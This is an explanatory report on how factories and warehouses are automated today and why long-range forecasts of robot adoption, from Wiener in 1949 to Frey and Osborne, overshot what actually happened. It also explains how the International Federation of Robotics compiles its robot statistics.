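# Why factory and warehouse automation has spread more slowly than forecast

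## How factories and warehouses are automated today

Automation means setting up machinery to work wholly or partly without a person guiding it. Factories have done this for more than a century. Jürgens writes in *Automation and Its Impact on Productivity and Workers* that Ford's Highland Park plant in Detroit already had more machines (about 15,000) than workers (about 13,000) in 1914. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the robot industry's association, estimates that about five million robots were in use in factories worldwide at the end of 2025.

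Automation is uneven even within one building. In well-equipped car plants, machines do almost all the pressing, welding and painting, while people fit most of the parts into the painted body. In highly mechanised warehouses, driverless vehicles carry the shelves, and people take the goods off the shelves by hand.

### From hand work to mobile robots

Hand work is any work a person does with bare hands or a hand-held tool, powered or not. One example is fitting a car's wiring harness, the bundle of cables that runs through the body. In Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *How far can vehicle assembly automation really go?*, Pedro Pacheco of the research firm Gartner says that in most cases only people can do this job, even in the most advanced factories.

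Fixed automation is machinery that makes one product or does one operation. It is fast and has a low cost per unit, but it is hard to change. A classic example is the row of transfer machines at Ford's engine plant in Cleveland, which began production in 1951. Transfer machines cut metal at one station after another and carry the workpiece between stations. The line was nearly 400 metres long and performed hundreds of operations on cylinder blocks, and according to Jürgens it needed only one supervisor and two maintenance workers. It was fast but hard to change because each station was built for one operation on one kind of part.

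A numerically controlled machine tool also cuts metal, but along a path that a programmer has stored as numbers. Such a milling machine can shape pump housings in the morning and brackets in the afternoon if an operator loads a different program and changes the clamps and cutters. It still only cuts, and a worker or another machine has to load the metal.

An industrial robot is a reprogrammable, multipurpose machine arm that can move in three or more axes and is used in industry, for example to spot-weld car bodies. The formal definition, on which official robot counts rest, comes from *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). IFR's *Industrial Robots* explains two of its terms. "Reprogrammable" means that users can change the motions without altering the mechanism. "Multipurpose" means that they can adapt the arm to a different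 application by physically altering it, for instance by swapping a welding gun for a gripper, which holds objects with jaws or suction cups. *Industrial robots*, from the engineers' association IEEE, likewise classes a machine as a robot if new software can switch it to a different part or process, and classes a single-purpose transfer machine as fixed automation.

In warehousing, "mobile robot" usually means a driverless vehicle that carries goods or shelves. One example is Hercules, a low vehicle that moves shelving around Amazon's warehouses and can lift up to 1,250 pounds (about 570 kilograms). Amazon entered the field in 2012 by buying the start-up Kiva Systems. ISO uses the term more widely, for any robot that travels under its own control. The IFR classes transport robots as service robots, so a warehouse can run thousands of them without adding to the count of industrial robots.

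### How a conventional robot works

OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, lists the main parts of a robot system in its technical manual: the arm, a controller, a hand-held control unit called a teach pendant, and a tool on the end of the arm to suit the job. Motors drive the joints, and sensors measure the position of each joint.

To set up a job, a programmer uses the pendant to steer the arm slowly from point to point and stores the points in the controller. In production, the controller repeatedly moves the joints through the stored positions at working speed. OSHA (1987) called this method "teach-and-repeat" and cited a recommended speed limit of 250 millimetres per second during teaching. Most installations still start with a pendant, although engineers can also write and test programs on a computer beforehand.

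The robot replays its stored path regardless of where the part is. If a door panel lies two centimetres to the left of its proper place, the welding gun closes two centimetres off. In its discussion of safety, OSHA's manual describes a robot's movements as predictable as long as the workpiece and surroundings stay constant. Manufacturers therefore build a structured environment, a workplace where every part arrives in a known place and orientation. Clamps and locating pins hold the sheets, trays keep small parts in fixed slots, and conveyors stop at the same spot each time. Sensors allow some variation. A camera can measure how far a known part has shifted, and the controller can then move the whole stored path by the same amount.

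The price of a robot arm does not cover integration, the engineering that turns a bare robot into a working installation, including tooling, sensors, safety equipment, programming and links to other machines. For *The State of Industrial Robotics* (2020), Sanneman, Fourie and Shah interviewed robot makers, manufacturers that use robots and research institutes in Europe. They found that factories often had to call in specialist firms, called integrators, even for small updates to a line, partly because each robot brand has its own programming interface. Integration costs lengthen the payback period, the years of net savings needed to recover the cost of an installation. They also recur in part at every changeover, when a line stops to be switched from one product to another. Sanneman and colleagues concluded that conventional robots often pay off only in high-volume production at large firms.

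According to the same interviews, robots were far less capable than people at gripping objects, such as when picking jumbled parts out of a bin. Better integration does not remove this weakness. Gripping is part of manipulation, which means changing the position or state of objects by touching them, as in grasping, placing, inserting or folding. Welding and painting need very little manipulation, because the clamps or the conveyor hold the object and the robot only has to bring a tool to it.

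### A car plant, shop by shop

Car plants best show the full range of automation, and they are the only sites with a long run of figures. Engineers there measure the degree of automation by dividing the number of process steps that machines carry out by the total number of steps in a given area. Jürgens warns that this measure usually covers only direct production, such as the welds in a body shop, and leaves out maintenance, quality checks and the supply of material. It also gives every step equal weight, however long a person would need to do it. The shares he collected for the years around 1990 already show today's pattern.

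| Area | Japanese carmakers, 1993 | VW Wolfsburg, 1991 | Average US plant, 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press shop | 94% | 95% | no figure |
| Body shop | 91% | 80% | 94% |
| Paint shop | 51% | 80% | 59% |
| Final assembly | 10% | 33% | 1.5% |

The Japanese column flatters its industry a little, since it averages the most highly automated lines of nine companies.

Car production starts with pressing. At BMW's new plant in Debrecen, Hungary, a crane feeds coils of steel and aluminium to a machine that cuts up to 80 flat blanks a minute, and a mechanical feeder passes each blank through a line of five presses. BMW Group (2025) reports an output of more than 10,000 parts a day. Cameras compare the finished panels with stored images and mark possible cracks, while employees mostly monitor and maintain the equipment. Switching to a different panel means exchanging the heavy tools that shape it.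 On a large press that VW commissioned in 2010, most of this exchange is automatic and takes minutes. No part of the plant has less manual work than the press shop, although hardly any of its equipment counts as robots.

Robots do most of the work in the body shop. At Debrecen, about 1,000 of them join roughly 450 sheets into a body with some 4,500 spot welds. When VW converted its Zwickau plant to electric cars, the automated share in the body shop rose from 85 to 89 per cent, according to Siemens (2020), which supplied the control equipment. In the part of the Wolfsburg body shop that made the Golf, however, Jürgens found in 2015 that about a fifth of the jobs were still manual work on the product itself, such as welding and finishing. Two thirds were jobs around the machines. About a third of these were simple tasks like feeding in parts, and the rest were monitoring, regulation, maintenance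 and other skilled work.

Painting was the least automated of the three in 1990 but has since caught up. At Debrecen, driverless vehicles carry the bodies between stations, machines apply the paint, and an automatic inspection system identifies flaws that need further work. BMW describes the painting as fully automated, but across the industry people still work in paint shops on preparation, quality assurance and special cases.

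Final assembly is less automated than the stages before it. Workers install the cables, carpets, dashboard, seats, trim and hundreds of other items while the car moves down a line. Each station has a cycle time, the time allowed for its operation on one car, and the benchmark has been about one minute since Henry Ford's day. Werner Geiger of the consultancy Agamus estimates in Automotive Manufacturing Solutions that 20 to 35 per cent of final assembly in Western Europe is automated. Machines mainly do heavy or highly standardised steps, such as the "marriage" that joins body and powertrain, the fitting of windows, and the test benches. VW's conversion of its Zwickau plant raised the automation of assembly there from 17 to 28 per cent, still below the level that Wolfsburg had reached in 1991 and barely exceeded in the following two decades.

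New plants are not necessarily more automated than older ones. The magazine reports that people do all the assembly at BMW's Debrecen plant, and BMW says most of the plant's employees work in assembly. The company redesigned the wiring harness as four smaller sections so that people could install it more easily. Some Chinese carmakers and newer entrants are trying to automate more of assembly, and Gartner expects at least one manufacturer to run a fully automated assembly line before 2030. Assembly has remained manual for so long mostly because parts are hard to manipulate and there are many model variants.

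Transport between the shops has been automated relatively quickly. At Debrecen, driverless trains take batteries to the point of installation and mobile robots deliver seats, though forklifts still unload the trucks. Hyundai's plant in Georgia, which the company treats as a test bed for the automated factory, has more than 1,000 robots, hundreds of driverless vehicles and more than 1,700 employees (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026).

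### An online-retail warehouse, from truck to truck

Amazon's warehouse in Kent, near Seattle, opened in 2016 and can handle more than a million items a day with about 3,500 workers. It is one of the better-equipped buildings of its kind. In *Behind the scenes of Amazon's automated Washington warehouse*, Stroh (2026) describes a July visit there for the trade publication Supply Chain Dive and notes that workers in a typical warehouse still walk to the shelves.

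Staff unload the trucks by hand and put the packages on a conveyor belt. Stowing is also done by hand. Workers take items out of plastic totes and place them in the compartments of a tall fabric or metal shelf called a pod. They can use any free compartment because a camera records where each item went, according to the Manufacturing Leadership Council's *Exploring Automation and Culture at Amazon*, which describes an earlier tour.

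Robots do most of the storage work. Hercules robots carry the pods around fenced areas on four floors and bring the right one to a worker when an order comes in. People enter these areas mainly to fix problems. Floor monitors restart stalled robots and clear fallen objects from their path. Each time a person must step in because a machine has failed or stopped is called an intervention. Amazon gives these workers a vest that signals nearby robots to slow down and then stop.

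A projector lights up the right section of the pod, and a worker takes out the item by hand and drops it in a tote. This environment is only partly structured. The pod arrives at a known place and the software has a record of the item's compartment, but items inside the compartment can lie in any position, such as a bottle across a paperback. Mobile robots can move the pods, but the contents are too disordered for a conventional robot arm to pick. Amazon has since added systems such as Sequoia, in which mobile robots feed a store of containers. Robot arms that pick goods are newer still.

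Sorting and packing are partly automated. Conveyors route orders by type to different packing areas. For single items, a machine measures the product and cuts the wrapping to fit. Workers pack orders with several items, while a computer suggests the box size and a dispenser supplies the tape. Employees then take the parcels to the dock for loading into trailers bound for sorting centres or delivery stations.

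### Why the task is the unit to study

A single automation figure for a whole factory would hide large differences between its shops. At Wolfsburg, machines do more than nine tenths of the steps in the body shop but only about a third in the assembly shop. The two shops share an owner, a site and a works council, so wages or a lack of capital cannot explain a gap of that size, and the work itself must account for much of it. Krzywdzinski (2020), in *Automation, Digitalization, and Changes in Occupational Structures in the Automobile Industry*, attributes the gap to complexity, meaning the variety of parts and steps, the variability of the surroundings, and the volume and speed of production.

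The usual statistics are much less detailed than this. Operational stock is the estimated number of robots in use at a given date, and robot density is the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. Krzywdzinski objects to using density as a general measure of automation, and two cases at VW support his objection. In 1997 the company replaced the transfer lines in Wolfsburg's final assembly with robots. The number of robots rose sharply, but the automated share rose only slightly, to about 33 per cent. In the press shop, new presses began to stamp large components in one piece that robots had previously welded together from smaller ones. VW then needed fewer welding robots, although it had not returned to manual work. Robot numbers are still the common measure because few companies publish better data.

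Diffusion and displacement also depend on the task. Diffusion is the spread of a technology among those who could use it, and the pool of possible users differs between operations. Among large carmakers, the automation of body welding was nearly complete by 1990, while the automation of assembly had hardly begun. Displacement occurs when machines take over workers' tasks, whether or not the employer lays anyone off. Between 1978 and 2015, machines took over many tasks in Wolfsburg's body shop, but the share of manual jobs in its assembly shop fell only from about 73 to 69 per cent. Assembly has come to make up a growing share of the industry's production work, partly because of this difference and partly because the range of models has widened. Further automation in the press and body shops can now save comparatively little labour.

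## What was forecast and what happened

Few forecasts about automation give both a number and a date, and only those that do can be checked against what happened. Most of these were made around 1950, in the early 1960s, in the early 1980s or in the 2010s. In each period, unemployment was high or a new way of controlling machines had just appeared, and often both were true.

### The automatic factory

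Around 1950, Time described an A. O. Smith plant in Milwaukee that nearly ran itself. The plant was then about thirty years old, and 75 men made 10,000 car frames a day there. Its automation was fixed, so it could make only frames. Computers seemed likely to make similar automation possible for work that varied.

When a large company asked the mathematician Norbert Wiener whether it should start making automatic controls, he refused to help and instead warned the president of the American car workers' union. His *Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (1949) described a cheap computer that would take readings from photoelectric cells and thermometers and use the results to move shafts. Wiener wrote that such equipment would lead to "the factory without employees", and gave an automatic car assembly line as an example. He guessed that a critical situation would arise in "some ten to twenty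 years", or much sooner if a war drew workers into the army. He repeated this estimate in a 1950 book, adding that the dates were largely an economic matter on which he was no expert.

Wiener's outer limit was therefore about 1970. The first industrial robot had started work in 1961 at a General Motors plant in New Jersey, lifting red-hot door handles out of a casting line. *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (The American Interest, 2020) reports that robots then "utterly failed to gain traction". *The Impacts of Industrial Robots* (Ayres and Miller, 1981) reproduces an estimate of 200 robots in the United States in April 1970. Wiener's own example was the assembly line, where the average American plant had automated only 1.5 per cent of the steps by 1989.

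In Language Log's *AI panics*, the linguist Mark Liberman thinks that Wiener underestimated how hard it is to recognise patterns, to control complex mechanisms and to combine the two. Wiener's book supports this view. He called the problem of giving machines sense organs "already effectively solved", but his instruments could only measure things like temperature or the thickness of a sheet of paper, not find a loose cable in a car body. One reader of the blog defended him by pointing to the robot of 1961 and to Fiat, which by 1979 was advertising a car as built by robots. That defence holds for welding car bodies, where robots did spread, but not for the assembly line.

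Others at the time were more guarded. The consultant John Diebold gave his 1952 book *Automation* the subtitle *The Advent of the Automatic Factory*, but he described automation as a way of thinking as much as a way of doing, and expected that firms would first have to rethink their products and processes. Such reservations did not spread widely. Time's *The Brain Builders*, from the mid-1950s, reported that businessmen already pictured a "big robot" that would run the production lines, correct faulty work, and inspect, package and ship the product.

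In 1960 Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of artificial intelligence, wrote the most quoted forecast of the period, that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts about artificial intelligence back to their sources, points out that Simon was writing only about technical capability. In the same passage Simon explained that employers would automate the tasks in which machines had the greatest relative advantage, and that people would keep the advantage in jobs requiring flexible manipulation in rough surroundings. He thought that engineers were "much further from replacing the eyes, the hands, and the legs" than from replacing the problem-solving part of the brain (quoted in Langlois 2002, *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*).

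Simon was wrong about the date, because no machine in 1980 could do every kind of work a person could do. His account of how people and machines would divide the work has proved much more accurate, and Langlois judges that it holds up remarkably well. Warehouse workers near Seattle still take goods off shelves that robots bring to them, which is the kind of job Simon expected people to keep doing.

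### Unemployment and the alarm of 1964

By the early 1960s the worry had shifted from the distant future to the present. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of academics, writers and activists, published a memorandum on what it called cybernation, the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The committee argued that cybernation gave the economy almost unlimited productive capacity while needing "progressively less human labor", and it proposed that the state guarantee everyone an income.

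The committee declined to predict the exact pace, but it made near-term claims that can be checked against later figures. It wrote that a permanently jobless class already existed and that demand could not grow fast enough to employ everyone. As evidence, it cited an official unemployment rate that had stayed at or above 5.5 per cent so far that decade, and output per hour that had risen by more than 3.5 per cent a year since 1960.

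That August, Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress to study the question. By the time the commission reported, in February 1966, unemployment had fallen to 3.8 per cent, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2014). In his introduction to the report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the commission's chairman, Howard Bowen, credited the fall to tax cuts and other fiscal policies. The commission's main finding, as Hunt and Hunt summarize it in *Human Resource Implications of Robotics* (1983), was that a sluggish economy, more than automation, had caused the unemployment.

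The committee had a partial defence, because it had written that only military and space spending was keeping unemployment from being several times higher, and the Vietnam War was growing when the rate fell. Bowen noted that the war would probably push unemployment down further. He also recorded facts that explain why people had been afraid. Output per hour had grown by about 3 per cent a year since 1947, compared with 2 per cent in the 35 years before, and factories had 700,000 fewer production and maintenance jobs than at the end of the Korean War. Annual productivity growth had risen, but only by about one percentage point, which a growing economy could absorb.

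*Automation*, an article in the journal Left and Right, said that the ruin Wiener had predicted for the 1950s appeared to have been delayed by at least 17 years.

### The robot boom of the 1980s

Interest in robots revived around 1980, when American carmakers were losing ground to Japanese rivals that used more of them. The forecasts that reached the public were large. In a study of the American workforce, Pat Choate expected robots and foreign competition to displace 10 to 15 million manufacturing workers and a similar number of service workers, many of them by the late 1980s. Cetron and O'Toole predicted as many as 1.5 million robot technicians by 1990. Newsweek printed an estimate of 800,000 jobs in building robots.

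Hunt and Hunt, economists at the Upjohn Institute in Michigan, collected these figures to refute them. They estimated that about 7,000 robots were at work in the United States at the end of 1982. Even the most optimistic people in the industry expected no more than 150,000 by 1990, so 1.5 million technicians would have meant ten for every robot. The claim about jobs in building robots was the least accurate. The U.S. Commerce Department's *National Security Assessment of the U.S. Robotics Industry* counted 1,345 employees at the surviving American robot companies in 1989.

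The forecasts from within the industry deserve more respect, since the forecasters knew the technology and the customers. Hunt and Hunt compared several. Joseph Engelberger, whose company Unimation had built the first industrial robot, expected growth of 35 per cent a year. Other forecasts came from Laura Conigliaro and Paul Aron, who followed the industry for investment firms, and from a panel of experts that the University of Michigan and a society of manufacturing engineers questioned in several rounds. Hunt and Hunt then made their own forecast by industry and task, with one scenario for slow economic growth and one for faster growth, assuming no technical breakthrough in either.

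| Forecaster | US robots expected in 1990 | Yearly growth needed from 7,000 at the end of 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt and Hunt, slow growth | 50,000 | 28% |
| Robot Institute of America | 75,000–100,000 | 34–39% |
| Aron | about 95,000 | 39% |
| Hunt and Hunt, faster growth | 100,000 | 39% |
| Conigliaro | 122,000 | 43% |
| Engelberger; Michigan expert panel | 150,000 | 47% |
| Outcome, 1991 | 37,000 | about 23% |

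The outcome figure comes from *U.S. Playing Catch-Up in the Robotics Race* (1991), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. The growth rate is calculated as if this were the stock at the end of 1990. If the figure is for the autumn of 1991, growth was nearer 21 per cent. Either way, the total was a quarter below the lowest forecast and about a quarter of the highest. Hunt and Hunt's forecast was too high even though they had set out to correct an exaggeration.

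Small differences in the growth rate change the forecast a great deal, as Hunt and Hunt showed with their own figures. From a base of 6,800 robots, eight years of growth at 30 per cent give about 55,000, and eight years at 40 per cent give about 100,000. All the forecasters extrapolated from recent growth. According to estimates that Ayres and Miller collected, the American stock grew from 200 robots in 1970 to about 4,000 in 1980, a little over 30 per cent a year. A technology can grow that fast for a while when a few hundred sales are enough to double the stock.

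The failure is clearer in annual sales than in the stock. Buyers took about 2,100 robots in 1981, and forecasts for 1990 ranged from 21,575 to 40,000. The Commerce Department counted 1,236 new orders in the third quarter of 1990. If that quarter was typical, the year's total was about 5,000, less than a quarter of the lowest forecast, and sales had grown by only about 10 per cent a year since 1981.

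American robot makers did worse than the market. Their shipments fell by a third between 1984 and 1989, from $225.5 million to $150.6 million, while imports doubled from $88.4 million to $181.4 million. The combined total hardly rose, so the market had stalled and foreign firms were taking a larger share of it. The industry lost money in four of the five years from 1985 to 1989, and in 1989 it used only 54 per cent of its capacity. Westinghouse and Cincinnati Milacron left the business. GMFanuc, a joint venture of General Motors and the Japanese company Fanuc, lost orders worth $90 million when carmakers cited slow sales and a shortage of cash. Its sales reached their low point in 1987 and had more than doubled by 1990.

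The Commerce Department gave several reasons. Early American robots were often too complicated, and buyers had expected unrealistic gains in productivity. Unskilled labour was plentiful and cheap in the United States, and the machinery in many older factories was hard to connect to robots. The department also blamed union bias against automation, although the Associated Press report describes car workers' representatives who helped install robots and arrange retraining.

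The forecast was wrong about assembly, as General Motors' plan shows. The company had 302 robots in 1980 and intended to have 14,000 in 1990. Welding robots were to increase from 138 to 2,700 and assembly robots from 17 to 5,000, which would have made assembly the largest use. Three quarters of the assembly robots were to arrive after 1985, and Hunt and Hunt observed that this many would have to wait for better technology or a reorganised factory floor. At the time, robots could not do most assembly tasks reliably at a reasonable cost, although the trade press implied that engineers would solve the problem very soon.

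Japan's stock of robots, meanwhile, grew at about the rate that forecasters had expected in the United States. Ayres and Miller put the Japanese stock at just over 11,000 at the start of 1981, using the American definition of a robot, and the Associated Press gave 176,000 in 1991. If the two counts are comparable, the stock grew by about 32 per cent a year for a decade. Robots of the 1980s could therefore spread that fast under favourable conditions. An analyst at the Commerce Department attributed their spread in Japan to scarcer and more expensive labour.

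### The precedent of numerical control

Numerically controlled machine tools, which came on the market in the mid-1950s, gave Hunt and Hunt a better guide to how fast robots would spread than the robot industry's expectations. Promoters of the tools promised, as robot makers did later, that reprogramming would make small batches almost as cheap as mass production. By the early 1960s some observers thought that machine-tool operators' jobs were in serious danger.

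After 25 years, only 3 to 4 per cent of American metal-cutting machine tools were numerically controlled. The number of numerically controlled tools grew from 8,100 in 1965 to 73,000 in 1981, or about 15 per cent a year, and shipments fell in seven of those sixteen years. Hunt and Hunt gave three reasons for the slow spread. The new tools had an advantage only for jobs that needed great precision or came in batches of moderate size. They required programming, a skill that most shops did not have. The hardware alone cost $150,000 to $200,000, too much for many small firms. In a 1978 survey of small firms that were likely candidates but did not use the technology, over 72 per cent had never evaluated it.

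The other precedent they examined was the digital computer, whose American stock grew by about 26 per cent a year from 1961 to 1979. Firms could install computers beside their existing operations, an advantage over robots, which have to fit into the production line.

A forecaster who ignored the robot industry and applied these two rates to 7,000 robots would have predicted between about 21,000 robots in 1990, at 15 per cent a year, and about 44,000, at 26 per cent. The actual figure was 37,000, within that range. Hunt and Hunt printed both histories and argued from them that production methods change gradually, yet their own forecast assumed faster growth than computers had achieved.

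### The date 2025

In the early 1980s, Ayres and Miller of Carnegie Mellon University estimated that existing robots could in theory replace about one million of the eight million American factory operators, and that robots with simple sight and touch could replace three million. They thought this would take at least twenty years. In an article that Hunt and Hunt quote, they added that it was "conceivable" that more sophisticated robots would replace almost all operators in manufacturing by 2025.

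That did not happen. American manufacturers still employed more than 12 million people in 2025, and roughly 70 per cent of them were production and other non-supervisory workers. That group is broader than the operators Ayres and Miller had in mind, but the number of operators alone is still not close to zero. Manufacturing employment was about 20.5 million in 1978, and robots account for only part of the decline since then. Trade and other gains in productivity also contributed.

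Ayres and Miller had described what was "conceivable", not what was likely, and in their 1981 report they expected the shift to programmable automation to continue for many decades. The weak point of their estimate was its basis, a survey in which 16 firms that used robots said what share of the work in 32 occupations robots could do. Hunt and Hunt doubted that production methods were similar enough across industries and firm sizes to generalise from these answers. Their main objection was to basing training policy on a theoretical figure with no firm date.

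### The 2010s

In 2011 Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles phones and other electronics for many brands, announced a plan to have a million robots within three years. It had about 10,000 at the time. All the world's factories had little more than a million, and robot makers sold about 166,000 that year. Foxconn would have had to add about twice that number every year to meet its target. In 2016, two years after the deadline, it had about 40,000 robots in its Chinese plants, or 4 per cent of the target. Like General Motors' plan, Foxconn's depended on automating assembly, in this case of small parts in products that change every year.

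Two years after Foxconn's announcement, the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne published *The Future of Employment* (2013), which became the best-known estimate of the decade. They judged that 47 per cent of American employment was at high risk of automation, meaning that it was in occupations that computer-controlled equipment could take over, "perhaps" within a decade or two. They did not try to predict how many jobs employers would actually automate, though headlines often reported the figure as a forecast that half of all jobs would disappear. The figure therefore cannot be judged as a forecast of job losses, and the two decades it allowed for technical change last until about 2033. Frey and Osborne also treated dexterous handling in cramped or untidy places as an obstacle to automation, as Simon had in 1960.

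In 2019, the manager responsible for Amazon's warehouse robotics cautiously estimated that full automation of warehouses was at least ten years away. The estimate still held in July 2026, when people were stowing and picking goods by hand at the company's well-equipped warehouse near Seattle. Because the estimate was a minimum, it would be wrong only if full automation arrived before 2029.

### Forecasts that proved too low

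Forecasters have also underestimated robot sales, mostly when predicting a few years ahead. The International Federation of Robotics, which publishes such forecasts every year in its *World Robotics* reports, expected in 2025 that factories would install 575,000 robots that year. Its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) puts the actual number above 600,000. China alone installed 354,000, almost 60,000 more than its previous record, an increase larger than the forecast's entire error.

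| IFR forecast made in | For installations in | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 2016 | 190,000 | about 294,000 |
| 2018 | 2021 | 630,000 | about 517,000 |
| 2021 | 2024 | 500,000 | about 542,000 |
| 2025 | 2025 | 575,000 | more than 600,000 |

The 2013 forecast had the largest percentage error. Installations in 2016 exceeded it by more than half, mainly because Chinese factories bought far more robots than the IFR had expected. In 2018, after several years of rapid growth, the IFR forecast too many installations. A downturn in the car and electronics industries followed, and then the pandemic. The IFR represents robot makers, who might gain from optimistic figures, but its forecasts have been both too high and too low.

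Unlike Wiener, the federation forecasts how many machines customers will order over the next few years, and it can check its forecasts against suppliers' reports within months. It does not forecast how many workers the machines will replace. Its current forecast is 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, or growth of about 7 per cent a year.

### How the long-range forecasts went wrong

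Some forecasters were wrong about what machines could do. Wiener thought engineers had solved sensing, and the trade press of the early 1980s thought they were about to solve assembly. An engineer could have tested these claims at the time by having a machine try to fit a part that was slightly out of place.

Another mistake was to assume that firms would adopt whatever worked. Numerical control worked, but for decades most machine shops had no reason to buy it. The chairman of Prab Robots, a Michigan manufacturer, wrote in 1981 that existing robot technology was already more than American industry could readily absorb, and the people Hunt and Hunt interviewed thought users' lack of understanding limited robots more than a lack of hardware did. Simon avoided the mistake in principle by separating what machines will be able to do from how employers will use them, but most people who quote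 him leave out the second question.

Writers who repeat theoretical estimates also tend to attach dates to them. Ayres and Miller's figures had a horizon of at least twenty years, and Hunt and Hunt blamed misreadings of that study for part of the confusion in the popular press about an imminent revolution. Thirty years later, the same thing happened to Frey and Osborne's estimate of 47 per cent.

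Finally, several forecasters mistook a recession for a permanent change. In 1961 the economist Walter Buckingham wrote that 160,000 unemployed people in Detroit would probably never go back to making cars, partly because automation had taken their jobs. Employment in the industry reached new peaks in the middle of that decade and its highest level in 1978. Writing during the deep recession of the early 1980s, Hunt and Hunt saw the pattern returning and warned against blaming robots for unemployment when the whole country had only 7,000 of them. That recession also kept robot sales flat in 1982, because companies postpone buying robots, like other equipment, when business is bad.

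### Was diffusion slow, or were the forecasts odd?

Hunt and Hunt argued in 1983 that new production methods always spread gradually, because firms replace equipment only as it wears out, have limited money and must train people. On this view, robots have spread at a normal pace and the forecasts were unrealistic. Growth rates support this argument. In the 1980s, robots spread through American industry faster than numerically controlled tools had and only a little more slowly than computers, one of the most successful technologies of the century. The world's stock of robots has since more than doubled in seven years, to five million, so adoption has not stagnated.

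The argument has two weaknesses. First, Japan had robots of the same generation and increased their number by perhaps 32 per cent a year, so the American pace was not inevitable but depended on wages, the state of the factories and what managers knew. Second, a growth rate does not show where the robots were used. General Motors expected assembly to overtake welding as the main use by 1990, and experts generally ranked it the most promising field. Yet carmakers had automated little of final assembly by then, and people still do most of it. If diffusion had merely been gradual, the automated share of assembly should have risen steadily, some way behind that of welding. At Volkswagen's main plant it instead reached about a third in the early 1990s and hardly changed for two decades.

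Robots thus spread overall at a fairly ordinary pace, as forecasters would have expected had they looked at earlier machines. But the same few tasks have gone unautomated for an unusually long time. The assembly-line workers whom Wiener expected to be gone by 1970 mostly fitted parts by hand, as their successors still do.

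## How many robots are in use, and why countries differ

Factories installed 603,000 industrial robots in 2025, according to *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (Popa, 2026), an article on the technology site The Next Web. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) estimates that the number of robots in use grew by 9 per cent to five million. China accounted for nearly all of the growth in installations. It installed 354,000 robots, 59 per cent of the world total, up from 295,000 in 2024. The rest of the world installed about 249,000, only some 2,000 more than the year before.

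The United States came second with almost 38,500 installations, overtaking Japan, where they fell by 19 per cent to about 36,200. South Korea installed 30,000 robots, Germany just under 25,000 and India 10,500. Installations in the European Union fell by 11 per cent. Robots in use are almost as concentrated as new installations, with five countries having three quarters of the total. IFR's *Foreword WR 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025) puts China's share of the world's industrial robots at 43.5 per cent at the end of 2024, Japan's at 9.7 per cent, the United States' and South Korea's at 8.4 per cent each, and Germany's at 6.0 per cent.

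### Industries and tasks

The electronics and car industries buy the most robots. Each accounted for a little under a quarter of the robots installed in 2024, according to IFR's *Executive summary World Robotics 2025* (2025).

| Buyer | Installed in 2022 | Installed in 2024 | Share in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical and electronics | 156,920 | 128,899 | 24% |
| Car industry | 136,112 | 126,088 | 23% |
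| Metal and machinery | 66,115 | 88,777 | 16% |
| Plastics and chemicals | 23,540 | 26,491 | 5% |
| Food | 15,107 | 20,792 | 4% |
| All others | 60,997 | 77,752 | 14% |
| Buyer not specified | 94,155 | 73,277 | 14% |

Over these two years the two largest groups bought fewer robots, while metal and machinery firms bought 34 per cent more and food producers 38 per cent more. Better labelling may explain part of the increase, because the number of robots with no specified buyer fell by about 21,000. But the four growing groups together bought about 48,000 more, so labelling could explain less than half of their increase.

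In China, electronics, cars, and metal and machinery made up 72 per cent of installations in 2025. Electronics firms installed 96,400 robots, carmakers and their suppliers 78,900, and metal and machinery firms 78,700, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Demand in other industries is erratic. Chinese food and drink producers installed 37 per cent fewer robots in 2025 after installing 86 per cent more in 2024, and textile firms installed 92 per cent fewer. Such large swings suggest that a few big projects make up much of the demand in these industries. The car industry accounts for a larger share of installations in the United States, with 13,500 of about 38,000 in 2025, according to preliminary figures in IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026).

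Nearly half of the robots installed in 2022 were for handling, about 16 per cent for welding and about 11 per cent for assembly. Handling robots serve another process, for example by loading a machine tool, taking plastic parts out of a mould or stacking boxes on a pallet. Assembly is still well behind, though General Motors had expected it to be the company's largest use of robots by 1990. These figures somewhat understate automatic assembly, because the IFR leaves out the special machines that place components on circuit boards and counts robots that only pass parts during assembly as handling robots.

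### Robots that carry goods

The driverless vehicles common in large warehouses appear in a separate report on service robots. According to IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), suppliers sold 117,500 professional service robots for transport and logistics in 2025, 21 per cent more than in 2024. These made up 47 per cent of all professional service robots sold. The category includes delivery robots as well as those that move materials inside buildings, so not all of them work in warehouses or factories.

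Sales figures do not show how many warehouses use such robots, because one company has a very large share of them. Amazon announced in mid-2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot, more than eight times the number of transport and logistics robots sold worldwide that year. A warehouse manager elsewhere could learn little from the global total about what comparable firms do.

### How the federation makes its figures

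The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) bases its robot counts on suppliers' sales reports, not on counts of robots in factories. According to *World Robotics 2025* (Müller, 2025), nearly all suppliers report their sales by country, industry and application, either directly or through a national association. Some report shipments instead of installations, so a robot can be counted while it is still in a warehouse or at an integrator's workshop. If a dealer exports a robot without telling the maker, the IFR counts it in the wrong country.

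The IFR calculates the operational stock by adding up the past 12 years of installations, which assumes that every robot works for exactly 12 years. Only Japan's association reports its own stock figure. A pilot study in 2000 suggested that the average life might be closer to 15 years. If that held today, the robots installed from 2011 to 2013 would still be running, and the world's stock would be about 5.5 million instead of 5 million. Cheap robots would lower the estimate, since Müller expects them to last less than five years. If every robot lasted only five years, the stock would be about 2.8 million. Neither extreme is likely, but the uncertainty is largest for China, where local makers sell many of the cheap models.

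The figures also leave out a great deal of automation. The IFR excludes press lines, transfer machines, equipment that only loads and unloads a particular machine tool, machines that assemble circuit boards, and the cranes and shuttles of automatic storage systems. If a mobile robot carries an arm, the IFR counts the arm as an industrial robot and the vehicle as a service robot.

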